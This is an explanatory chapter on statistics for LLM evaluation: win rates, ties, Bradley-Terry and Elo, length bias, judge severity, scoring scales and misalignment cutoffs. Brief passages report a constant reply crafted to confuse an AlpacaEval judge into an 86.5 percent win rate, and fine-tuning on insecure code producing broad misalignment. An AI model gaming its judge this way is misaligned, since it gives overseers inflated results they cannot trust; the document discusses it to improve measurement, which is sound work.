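
The usual formula counts a tie as half a win. With W wins, L losses and T ties:

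win rate = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, uses this formula. It presents each pair to its judge in both orders and counts the pair as a tie if the judge's preference changes with the order.

Suppose a steered model wins 30 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60. The formula gives 60 percent. A paper that left out the ties would report 75 percent, and one that counted ties as losses would report 30 percent. Readers can convert between these figures only if the paper publishes all three counts.

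Some benchmarks average the judge's confidence instead of counting wins. One is AlpacaEval, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and then modifies. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the tested model and to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge and gives a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge gave 60 percent on every instruction, AlpacaEval would report 60 percent, but a count of the favored responses would give 100 percent.

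### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo points

The Bradley–Terry model turns win rates into differences in strength. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each model i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)]

This is the softmax formula with two strengths in place of two logits, so the log-odds of winning equal the difference in strength:

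log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = s_i − s_j

Elo points, which come from chess, are another unit for this difference. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of natural log-odds is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points.

| Win rate | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 301 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 512 |
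| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |

A rise in win rate from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to the log-odds, or 70 Elo points. A rise from 85 to 95 percent adds 1.21, or 210 points, which is three times as much. The 64 percent win rate in the imagined sycophancy experiment corresponds to a difference of 100 Elo points. With 200 comparisons and no ties, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 150 points.

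Elo ratings can make small differences look large because their zero is arbitrary and the ratings often exceed 1,000. *Arena-Rank* is the ranking software behind LMArena, a large public site where users vote on pairs of responses. In an example leaderboard published with the software, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1,061. The 63-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 59 percent for Pro.

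For two models, converting a win rate to log-odds only changes the unit. With three or more, the Bradley–Terry model also assumes that differences in strength add up, which may be false. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the predicted odds of A beating C are 3.5, a win rate of 77.8 percent. Researchers who compare many models choose the strengths that make all the observed wins and losses most likely, even if no set of strengths fits them exactly.

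The original model does not allow for ties. The Davidson model adds a parameter for how common they are. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, it keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of the exponentiated strengths. For the steered model, with 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, this ratio is 3 to 1, or 191 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss gives 1.5 to 1, or 70 points.

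The choice matters less for rankings. *ORAV* ranked its systems in the same order under 12 combinations of tie model, treatment of order conflicts and choice of data. But *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws.

### How often, not how much

Suppose one intervention only removes a needless compliment from every reply. A judge who always notices will prefer the new replies, for a win rate of 100 percent. A second intervention stops the model from endorsing dangerous medical claims on 20 percent of prompts and leaves its other replies unchanged. It wins 20 percent of comparisons and ties the rest, for a win rate of 60 percent if each tie counts as half a win. Most people would consider the second improvement far more important.

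Converting to log-odds doesn't solve this problem. The first intervention's estimated advantage is infinite because it never loses. "Strength" in the Bradley–Terry model describes how consistently the judge prefers one model, so a small difference in quality that the judge detects reliably can produce a large difference in strength.

Other fields have the same difficulty. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, reports a skill score alongside win rates because win rates don't reflect how large the differences are. The skill score is the average reduction in forecasting error, calculated with a geometric mean. A method that cut the error by 1 percent on every task would have a win rate of 100 percent and a skill score of 1 percent. A method that halved the error on 60 tasks and raised it by 1 percent on the other 40 would have a win rate of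 60 percent and a skill score of 34 percent.

Unlike forecasting error, the quality of a written reply has no natural scale. Alongside the win rate, an alignment study can still report a measure of how much replies differ in quality, such as a judge's numerical score or the share of replies with a serious fault.

### The argument for relying on win rates

Despite this limitation, *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. Preference learning trains a model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The data record only which response someone chose, so any claim about how much better it was needs a further assumption.

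Their proof starts with two requirements for an evaluation. First, when there is only one prompt, one possible response from the model and one from the opponent, the model's score must rise whenever the probability that the judge prefers its response rises. Second, the score for a mixture of models must be the average of their scores, weighted by how often each occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 in 30 percent of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its score must be 0.3 times model 1's score plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

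Any finite set of prompts and responses is a mixture of these simplest cases. Applying the second requirement to the prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses in turn breaks the overall score into a weighted sum, and the first requirement fixes the form of each term:

score = Σ p(x) · p(y|x) · p₀(y₀|x) · h(P(y beats y₀ | x))

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, y₀ is the opponent's response and h is any strictly increasing function. The score is the ordinary win rate if h leaves the win probability unchanged, and the average log-odds of winning if h converts that probability to log-odds.

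The theorem therefore allows a family of measures that can rank interventions differently, and it doesn't determine which intervention had the larger effect. As with answer probabilities, one prompt with a near-certain outcome can dominate an average of log-odds, so the average log-odds can be higher for one intervention while the ordinary win rate is higher for another.

The second requirement can also be challenged in safety research. It rules out judging a model by its worst 1 percent of responses, even though a developer may care most about those. Someone with information beyond preferences, such as how much harm each response would cause, has no reason to evaluate models only by win rates.

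Many training methods use a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical reward r. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that response y beats response y₀ equal r(y) − r(y₀). Averaging over both models' responses gives the tested model's average reward minus the opponent's. Because the opponent is fixed, the tested model's average reward equals its average log-odds of winning plus a constant. If preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, this equality fails, and a rise in average reward need not mean a higher win rate. Even when it holds, the average log-odds generally differ from the log-odds of the overall win rate, because log-odds are a nonlinear function of probability.

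Zhang and Ranganath also prove how high a win rate can get when a model is trained on the better of two of its own responses. Suppose researchers sample two responses per prompt, keep the one the judge prefers, and train the model until it reproduces the distribution of the kept responses exactly. Its win rate against the original model is then 0.5 plus twice the variance of the responses' average probabilities of winning. That variance can't exceed 1/12, so the win rate can't exceed 67 percent. A win rate of 67 percent can therefore come from choosing between responses that the original model could already write.

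### Dependence on the opponent

Even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the number of percentage points an improvement adds to a win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose an intervention adds 0.5 to a model's strength. Against an equally strong opponent, its win rate rises from 50 to 62 percent. Against an opponent whose strength is 3 units higher, it rises from 4.7 to 7.6 percent. Papers that report win rates against GPT-4 Turbo before and after training can therefore make an effect look small. Under Bradley–Terry, a model whose win rate rises from 20 to 25 percent would beat its earlier version 57 percent of the time.

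A very strong or very weak opponent also wastes data. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts with five judges, for 866,250 comparisons in total. The paper then tests how well comparing every model with a single opponent recovers the full ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.96 when the opponent was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons couldn't distinguish between the others.

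The researchers call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the shared opponent. On average, 45 percent of prompts were informative when o3 was the opponent and 61 percent when o3 Mini was. A study needs 617 informative prompts to detect, with 80 percent power, that one model does better on 55 percent of them. It would therefore need 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini, the best case, and 1,372 with o3, more than the benchmark contains.

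Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had judges distinguish slight wins from clear ones, a distinction that ordinary win rates ignore. At an average level of informativeness, a test that used these margins needed 930 prompts instead of 1,143. They recommend skipping the shared opponent when there is a natural comparison, such as a new training method against the one it modifies. For most alignment experiments, this means comparing the changed model directly with its baseline.

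Benchmarks that rank many models often use several opponents. In *JP-TL-Bench*, Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) compare each candidate's Japanese–English translations with those of 20 fixed models, making 1,400 comparisons per candidate. They fit a Bradley–Terry model and report win rates and a score from 0 to 10. Keeping the opponents fixed stops a model's score from drifting as others join the leaderboard.

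The score is ten times the model's expected win probability against an opponent of average strength, so it compresses differences at the top. The two best models score 9.94 and 9.89, a gap of 0.05 points, or about 0.6 in log-odds. The gap between two mid-ranked models, which score 5.12 and 4.67, is nine times as large in points but only 0.18 in log-odds.

### Non-transitive judges

A judge is non-transitive if it prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. No single scale of strength can describe such preferences, so a model's apparent improvement may depend on which opponent the researchers chose. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlpacaEval's instructions, 20 models and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four resulting probabilities.

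The first analysis covered four sets of three models. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which the preferences were non-transitive. In the columns labeled "with ties", an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent counted as a tie.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
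| Both large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, then small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, then large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Both small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

The higher figures are partly due to how the study defines a tie. Suppose a judge picks A over B with probability 53 percent and C over B with probability 51 percent. Under Bradley–Terry, it picks A over C with probability 52 percent. Under the study's rules, A beats B but C ties with both, which counts as non-transitive even though the judge is consistent. The columns without ties are better evidence of true loops. These were rare, but were most common for GPT-4 Turbo when the models were similar. Alignment experiments often compare similar models, because an intervention may change only a few responses.

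Part of the non-transitivity came from the order in which the responses were shown. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversing the order changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96 percent of instructions. Showing GPT-4 Turbo both orders, instead of one chosen at random, reduced non-transitive cases by 17 to 44 percent.

The overall win rates among all 20 models contained no loops, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but they departed from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo won 50 percent of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent, a difference of 33 Elo points.

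This gap doesn't prove that the judge was inconsistent. Averaging over prompts can produce one even if the judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly on each prompt, as in this invented example:

| Comparison | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| B against C | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| A against C | 73% | 73% | 73% |

One would predict from the first two averages that A beats C 61 percent of the time, but the true figure is 73 percent. The models have different strengths on different prompts, which a single number per model can't represent.

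Whatever the cause, the opponent affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the opponent in turn, and only 20 percent of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61 percent of models had the same position in any two rankings. These figures don't show how far models moved, and closely matched models can swap places by chance.

The researchers recommend comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for response length, this modestly raised the Spearman rank correlation with human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. Fitting one strength per model doesn't remove loops from the data, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that many loops can make the fitted rankings unstable or distorted.

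### Length bias and the constant reply

Judges often prefer longer responses, so an intervention that makes a model wordier can raise its win rate without improving the content. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-4 Turbo compete against itself on AlpacaEval. One copy had a win rate of 64.3 percent when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9 percent when told to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information. The 64.3 percent is equivalent to a gain of 102 Elo points, though only the instruction about length had changed.

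To correct for this, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms:

log-odds of winning = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(standardized length difference) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the difference in strength between model m and opponent b. The second is the effect of length, which the tanh function limits so that each extra sentence matters less. The third accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities when the length difference is set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the opponent's.

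Length control reduced the detailed copy's win rate from 64.3 to 51.6 percent and raised the concise copy's from 22.9 to 41.9 percent. Across models, it raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). The correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23 to 29 percent by changing only the requested length.

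The controlled and uncontrolled figures estimate different quantities. If an intervention helps by adding a needed safety warning, the extra length is part of the benefit, and the correction may remove some of that benefit. If the changed model's responses are almost always longer, the data contain few pairs of equal length, so the estimate at equal length also relies heavily on the formula. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) proposes comparing responses of similar length directly, which reduces the reliance on a formula.

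Leaderboards based on human votes now make similar corrections. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, added length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages to its Bradley–Terry model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

These corrections cover only the biases that researchers have thought to include. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every AlpacaEval instruction. The reply included text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified model on the leaderboard. Taken at face value, that win rate places the constant reply 323 Elo points above GPT-4 Turbo.

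The same judgments gave an uncorrected win rate of 76.9 percent when averaged as probabilities and 84.0 percent when counted as wins and losses. Length control increased the overstatement because the reply was short and the formula raised its score for that. The researchers designed this reply to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so it doesn't show how much ordinary win rates are inflated. But training a model to score well with a particular judge could exploit similar weaknesses by accident. Comparing a sample of responses by hand, or with a different judge, would reveal a failure this extreme.

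## What does a judge's score say about the size of an effect?

A judge's score should measure how much one reply differs from another, which a win rate does not. How well the score does this depends on the judge, the grading scale and how researchers summarize the scores.

### How a judge produces a score

Researchers give the judge a prompt, a reply and a rubric, and ask for a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. If the judge is a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The software then samples a score from these probabilities or takes the most likely one.

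A judge model often gives the same reply different scores when it is sampled repeatedly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Each judge scored every reply ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the most consistent judges, 70 to 80 percent of scores matched the most common score for that reply, but for some others only 40 to 50 percent did.

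Scores also bunched near the top, which produced many ties. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 3.3 70B put 50.1 percent of pairs in the same order as GPT-4 and gave equal scores to another 42.5 percent. On the 1–10 scale, agreement rose to 61.2 percent and ties fell to 27.1 percent. But the share of pairs in the opposite order also rose, from 7.4 to 11.7 percent, so some of the new distinctions were wrong.

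A probability-weighted average makes finer distinctions without sampling. It multiplies each number n on the scale by the probability of its token and adds the results:

score = Σ n · p(n)

Suppose a judge gives a reply a 10 percent chance of a 3, 60 percent of a 4 and 30 percent of a 5. The average weighted by these chances is 4.2. After steering, the chances are 30, 60 and 10 percent, and the average is 3.8. The most likely score is 4 both times, so reporting only that score would hide the change.

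If 20 percent of the probability went to tokens that aren't numbers, the first score would be 3.36 instead of 4.2, unless the researchers divided by the total probability of the valid numbers. On a 0–100 scale, the formula also works only if each number is a single token. If a model writes 85 as an 8 followed by a 5, the first token's probabilities cover only the first digit.

In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, weighted scores generally matched or beat ordinary 1–10 scores at picking the preferred reply. For strong judges, both correlated at about 0.6 with ratings by people or GPT-4. Another method is to ask the judge whether the reply is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This also picked preferred replies well, but its scores clustered near 0 and 1 and correlated less with the ratings. A method can therefore rank replies well but poorly measure how much they differ in quality.

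### Is a move from 20 to 40 equal to one from 60 to 80?

Equal differences in a judge's score may not represent equal differences in quality. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, use a nine-point rubric for workplace tasks on which 5 means that a reply needs moderate edits, 6 that it needs minor edits, and 7 that it is just good enough to use unchanged. Moving from 5 to 6 therefore saves some editing, but the next step removes the need for it. Lyu and Thompson state explicitly that they do not claim these steps are equal.

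If scores are only ordinal, renumbering them can change which intervention looks stronger. In the invented example below, intervention X moves half of all replies from 20 to 40, and intervention Y moves 40 percent of all replies from 60 to 80. All other scores stay the same. The second row renumbers 20, 40, 60 and 80 as 10, 20, 50 and 90.

| Numbering | Rise in mean score, X | Rise in mean score, Y |
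|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 10, 20, 50, 90 | 5 | 16 |

Collecting more replies wouldn't settle which intervention is stronger. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about leaderboards that average ordinal scores. It cites research by Liddell and Kruschke showing that such averaging can distort or even reverse estimated effects.

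If an intervention raises the share of replies at or above some scores and lowers it at none, the mean score rises under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. If the share rises at some scores and falls at others, the direction of the effect can depend on the numbering. Suppose every baseline reply scores 60, while half of the steered replies score 20 and half score 90. The mean falls from 60 to 55. If the rubric had numbered the same three levels 50, 60 and 95, the mean would have risen from 60 to 72.5.

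One summary that does not change when the scores are renumbered is the probability that a randomly chosen steered reply scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline reply, counting ties as half. In this example it is 50 percent under both numberings. Like a win rate, it measures how often steered replies score higher but not by how much, so a plot of the full distribution is a useful addition.

### Severity and compression

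Two judges can rank replies about equally well and still score them at very different levels. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade, three times each, 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which has five criteria worth 200 points each. The models' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

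Correlation doesn't measure a judge's severity, because subtracting 189 from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Someone who chose a judge by correlation alone would not know what level of scores to expect.

Trained human graders differ much less in severity than models do. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained graders differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while those of the most and least severe of 11 models differed by 15 to 33 percent. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among models as among graders.

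A judge's constant severity cancels out when the same judge scores the baseline and the intervention. If it always deducts 50 points, both means fall by 50 and the difference between them stays the same. On identical essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that graded its baseline with one version and its steered model with the other could therefore report a large effect even if steering did nothing.

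All five version changes in the study shifted the scores, by 19 to 133 points. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. Grading baseline and steered replies in the same run, with the same judge version, avoids the problem.

Subtracting a baseline score removes a constant offset in a judge's scores but not compression of the scale. Suppose a judge gives each reply 30 points plus half of its true score. A true rise from 40 to 60 then appears as a rise from 50 to 60, so the measured effect is 10 points instead of 20.

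Sunkavalli found apparent compression in the models' scores. They averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. These figures overstate the compression because human scores contain errors. The essays with the highest human scores include some that the graders overrated, so even a perfect judge would score that group lower on average.

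The English essays allowed a better test because two people had graded each one. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the models' scores with the second person's. Compression remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth, so researchers need to check for it with their own rubric.

Correcting a judge's scores against human grades removes only part of the error. With 100 human-graded essays per judge, subtracting the average bias cut the root-mean-square error from 191 to 160 points, and adjusting the spread as well cut it to 154. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which shifting or rescaling the scores can't remove.

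Such corrections also don't transfer well to other rubrics. When the models gave the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model.

### Choosing a grading scale

Experiments that change only the scale give conflicting results about which scale is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one side consistently scores higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

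These results only weakly support a general rule of using a 0–5 scale. The average gap between human and model scores was 11.1 percent of the range on the 0–5 scale, slightly less than the 12.2 percent on 0–10. The best scale also varied by benchmark. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for open-ended chat, though each benchmark supplied only 25 items.

The human raters may account for part of the dip on the 0–10 scale. Agreement among the male raters fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the models rose slightly, from 0.944 to 0.950.

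A more useful test for comparing effects is whether a model scores the same item consistently on different scales. Li and colleagues converted all scores to a range of 0 to 1 and calculated the agreement between each model's three scores for the same item. Agreement averaged 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for open-ended chat, where the small Mistral 7B model reached only 0.48. Multiplying a 0–5 score by 20 therefore doesn't reliably produce the score the same judge would give on a 0–100 scale.

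*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 numerical scoring formats, keeping the replies, criteria and judge fixed. GPT-5-mini wrote and scored the replies, and the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 scale using the lowest and highest scores its format allowed. The table gives the average score for open-ended requests (Arena-Hard), explicit instructions (IFEval) and math problems (MATH-500).

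| Format | Arena-Hard | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 85.4 |

Few researchers would use the last two formats, but even moving from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the Arena-Hard average by 4.1 points. An alignment researcher who compared a new result with an earlier one on another scale could mistake such a gap for an effect. Across all formats and benchmarks, 14.2 percent of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

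One cause is that the judge tends to give familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, its most common score was 5, which converts to 100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent reply cut large disagreements for the 6.2–7.2 scale from 64.8 to 3.2 percent of cases on MATH-500, but only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent on Arena-Hard.

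In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report more reassuring results. They combined ten models, three prompts and four scales into 120 judge designs, which rated more than 500 sentences for sentiment and a similar number for toxicity. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, a design's average score typically differed from the average human rating by only 0.11 points.

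Changing the scale alone could still shift the average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, mostly because of the scale from −3 to 3. Its midpoint, 0, converts to 4 on the 1–7 scale, which means moderately toxic. But a judge may use 0 for a neutral sentence with no toxicity, which should get a 1. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average shift from changing the scale was 0.07 points.

The errors in this study are probably smaller than those in Sunkavalli's because judging the tone of a sentence is simpler than grading an essay on five criteria. Rating a long reply for sycophancy or deception seems closer to essay grading, so alignment researchers have good reason to test their own judge before trusting its scale. The evidence supports using one ordinary scale with described levels throughout an experiment rather than searching for a universally best one.

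### Models that estimate severity and thresholds

Statistical models from educational testing can separate the quality of a reply from the habits of its judge. The many-facet Rasch model, which Katoch and colleagues recommend for LLM judges, treats each score as a series of steps:

log [P(score k) / P(score k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the model or reply, δ is the difficulty of the prompt, α is the severity of the judge, and τ_k is the threshold for moving from score k−1 to score k. All four are measured in log-odds. The thresholds need not be equally spaced, so the step from 2 to 3 can be much harder than the step from 1 to 2.

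In an invented example, an honesty rubric runs from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −2, −0.5 and 2.5, and the prompt has a difficulty of 0. An intervention raises the quality of replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores the model predicts for two judges.

| Judge | Severity | Baseline | After the intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 1.61 | 1.98 | +0.37 |
| Severe | 1.5 | 0.89 | 1.39 | +0.50 |

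The replies improved by the same amount for both judges, but the severe judge's scores rose more because the lenient judge had already given many baseline replies a 2, and the last threshold makes a 3 hard to reach. If the lenient judge had scored the baseline and the severe judge the new replies, the average would have fallen from 1.61 to 1.39 despite the improvement. Researchers can recover the true gain of 1 by fitting the model to both judges' scores, if the judges scored some of the same replies.

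The graded response model uses a different formula:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a reply has a 50 percent chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination a, which can differ between judges, measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. If a is 2, a reply 1 unit above the threshold has an 88 percent chance of scoring k or more. If a is 0.5, it has a 62 percent chance. The model can therefore describe judges who respond weakly to real differences in quality, which a model with only a severity parameter can't do.

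Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied this model to seven judges. They treated the original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, as separate raters of the same replies. No judge met their standards for consistency and reliability on every rubric. When they replaced a three-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue with a five-point scale, the reliability of the quality estimates rose from 0.57–0.87 across judges to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

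Choi and colleagues also explain why thresholds are hard to compare. A judge that uses all five scores has four thresholds, but one that gives only 3s, 4s and 5s has two, because its data don't show where it would start giving a 2. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the quality estimates instead.

However, those estimates have no natural zero or unit. In the model, quality is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers fitted it separately to baseline and steered replies, both groups would center on 0, and the effect would appear as a difference in thresholds instead of quality. They need to fit both groups together with the same thresholds.

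The Rasch model assumes that a judge's scores are independent once the model accounts for quality, difficulty and severity. Sunkavalli found strong violations of this assumption in the essay data, where one overall impression can influence the scores on all five criteria. Two fitting methods ranked the judges identically but spread them over different ranges of log-odds, so the size of the differences between judges depended on the method even in this unit. Sunkavalli therefore used raw points as the main measure and the model only as a description.

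Katoch and colleagues also point out that the Rasch model assumes quality has a single dimension, even though a reply can be honest but unhelpful. They add that correcting for known biases doesn't prove that what remains is what researchers wanted to measure.

### How a cutoff turns scores into a rate

Researchers often convert scores into a behavior rate by calculating the share of replies beyond a cutoff. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Misalignment* to measure emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave more broadly. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, then asked it unrelated questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discarded answers scoring below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30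 for alignment. The misalignment rate was about 20 percent on eight selected questions.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) keeps both cutoffs, which makes the rates easier to compare, but the cutoffs are still conventions. In the invented example below, models A and B were fine-tuned differently, and each figure is the percentage of answers below the cutoff.

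| Cutoff for misalignment | Baseline | Model A | Model B | Effect on A (points) | Effect on B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | +10 | +1 |
| Below 30 | 1 | 12 | 8 | +11 | +7 |
| Below 50 | 5 | 15 | 40 | +10 | +35 |

Model A gives a few extremely bad answers, while model B gives many mildly bad ones. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, A looks more misaligned, but if the cutoff is 50, B does. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only one would miss how the models differ.

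A rate also doesn't measure how far each score moved. An intervention that lowered every answer's score from 31 to 29 would raise the misalignment rate from 0 to 100 percent, while one that lowered every score from 90 to 35 would leave the rate at 0.

The coherence cutoff shrinks the denominator of the misalignment rate by excluding incoherent answers. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the other 60 are misaligned. Then 20 percent of coherent answers are misaligned, but only 12 percent of all answers are. An intervention that made some harmless answers incoherent would raise the first figure without producing more misaligned answers.

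When a cutoff is used to classify answers as misaligned, the judge's severity can change the measured effect, even if the same judge scores everything. Suppose half of the baseline answers score 40 and half score 60, and an intervention lowers every score by 15. If scores below 30 count as misaligned, the misalignment rate rises from 0 to 50 percent. A judge who is 15 points harsher gives the baseline answers 25 and 45, and the changed ones 10 and 30. The rate is then 50 percent both before and after the intervention, so the measured effect on the rate disappears, although the mean score falls by 15 points with either judge.

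Lyu and Thompson show that the share of replies rated acceptable can depend heavily on the judge. They compared 33 judge setups with workers who had experience in the relevant occupation, using 4,501 ratings of AI replies to workplace tasks. A score of 7 or more out of 9 counted as acceptable. Workers accepted 61.1 percent of replies, while the judges' rates ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave almost every reply an 8.

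Most of the judges had some ability to rank replies. When a worker preferred one of two replies to the same task, 25 of the 33 judge setups agreed with the worker at least 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half. But a simple predictor that used only the words in the reply and was trained on other workers' ratings reached 64.3 percent, close to the best judge's 65.8 percent. Agreement on order is weak evidence that a judge can assess quality, and even weaker evidence that its acceptance rate is right.

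A nearly correct average score doesn't guarantee a correct acceptance rate either. GPT-OSS 120B, scoring replies one at a time, averaged only 0.12 points above the workers but accepted 78.4 percent of replies, 17.3 percentage points too many. Its scores bunched near the cutoff, so a small shift changed many verdicts. Because each reply had only one worker rating, Lyu and Thompson can't say who was right about any particular reply. But random worker errors would not easily explain the large differences between the judges' rates, since all the judges scored essentially the same replies.

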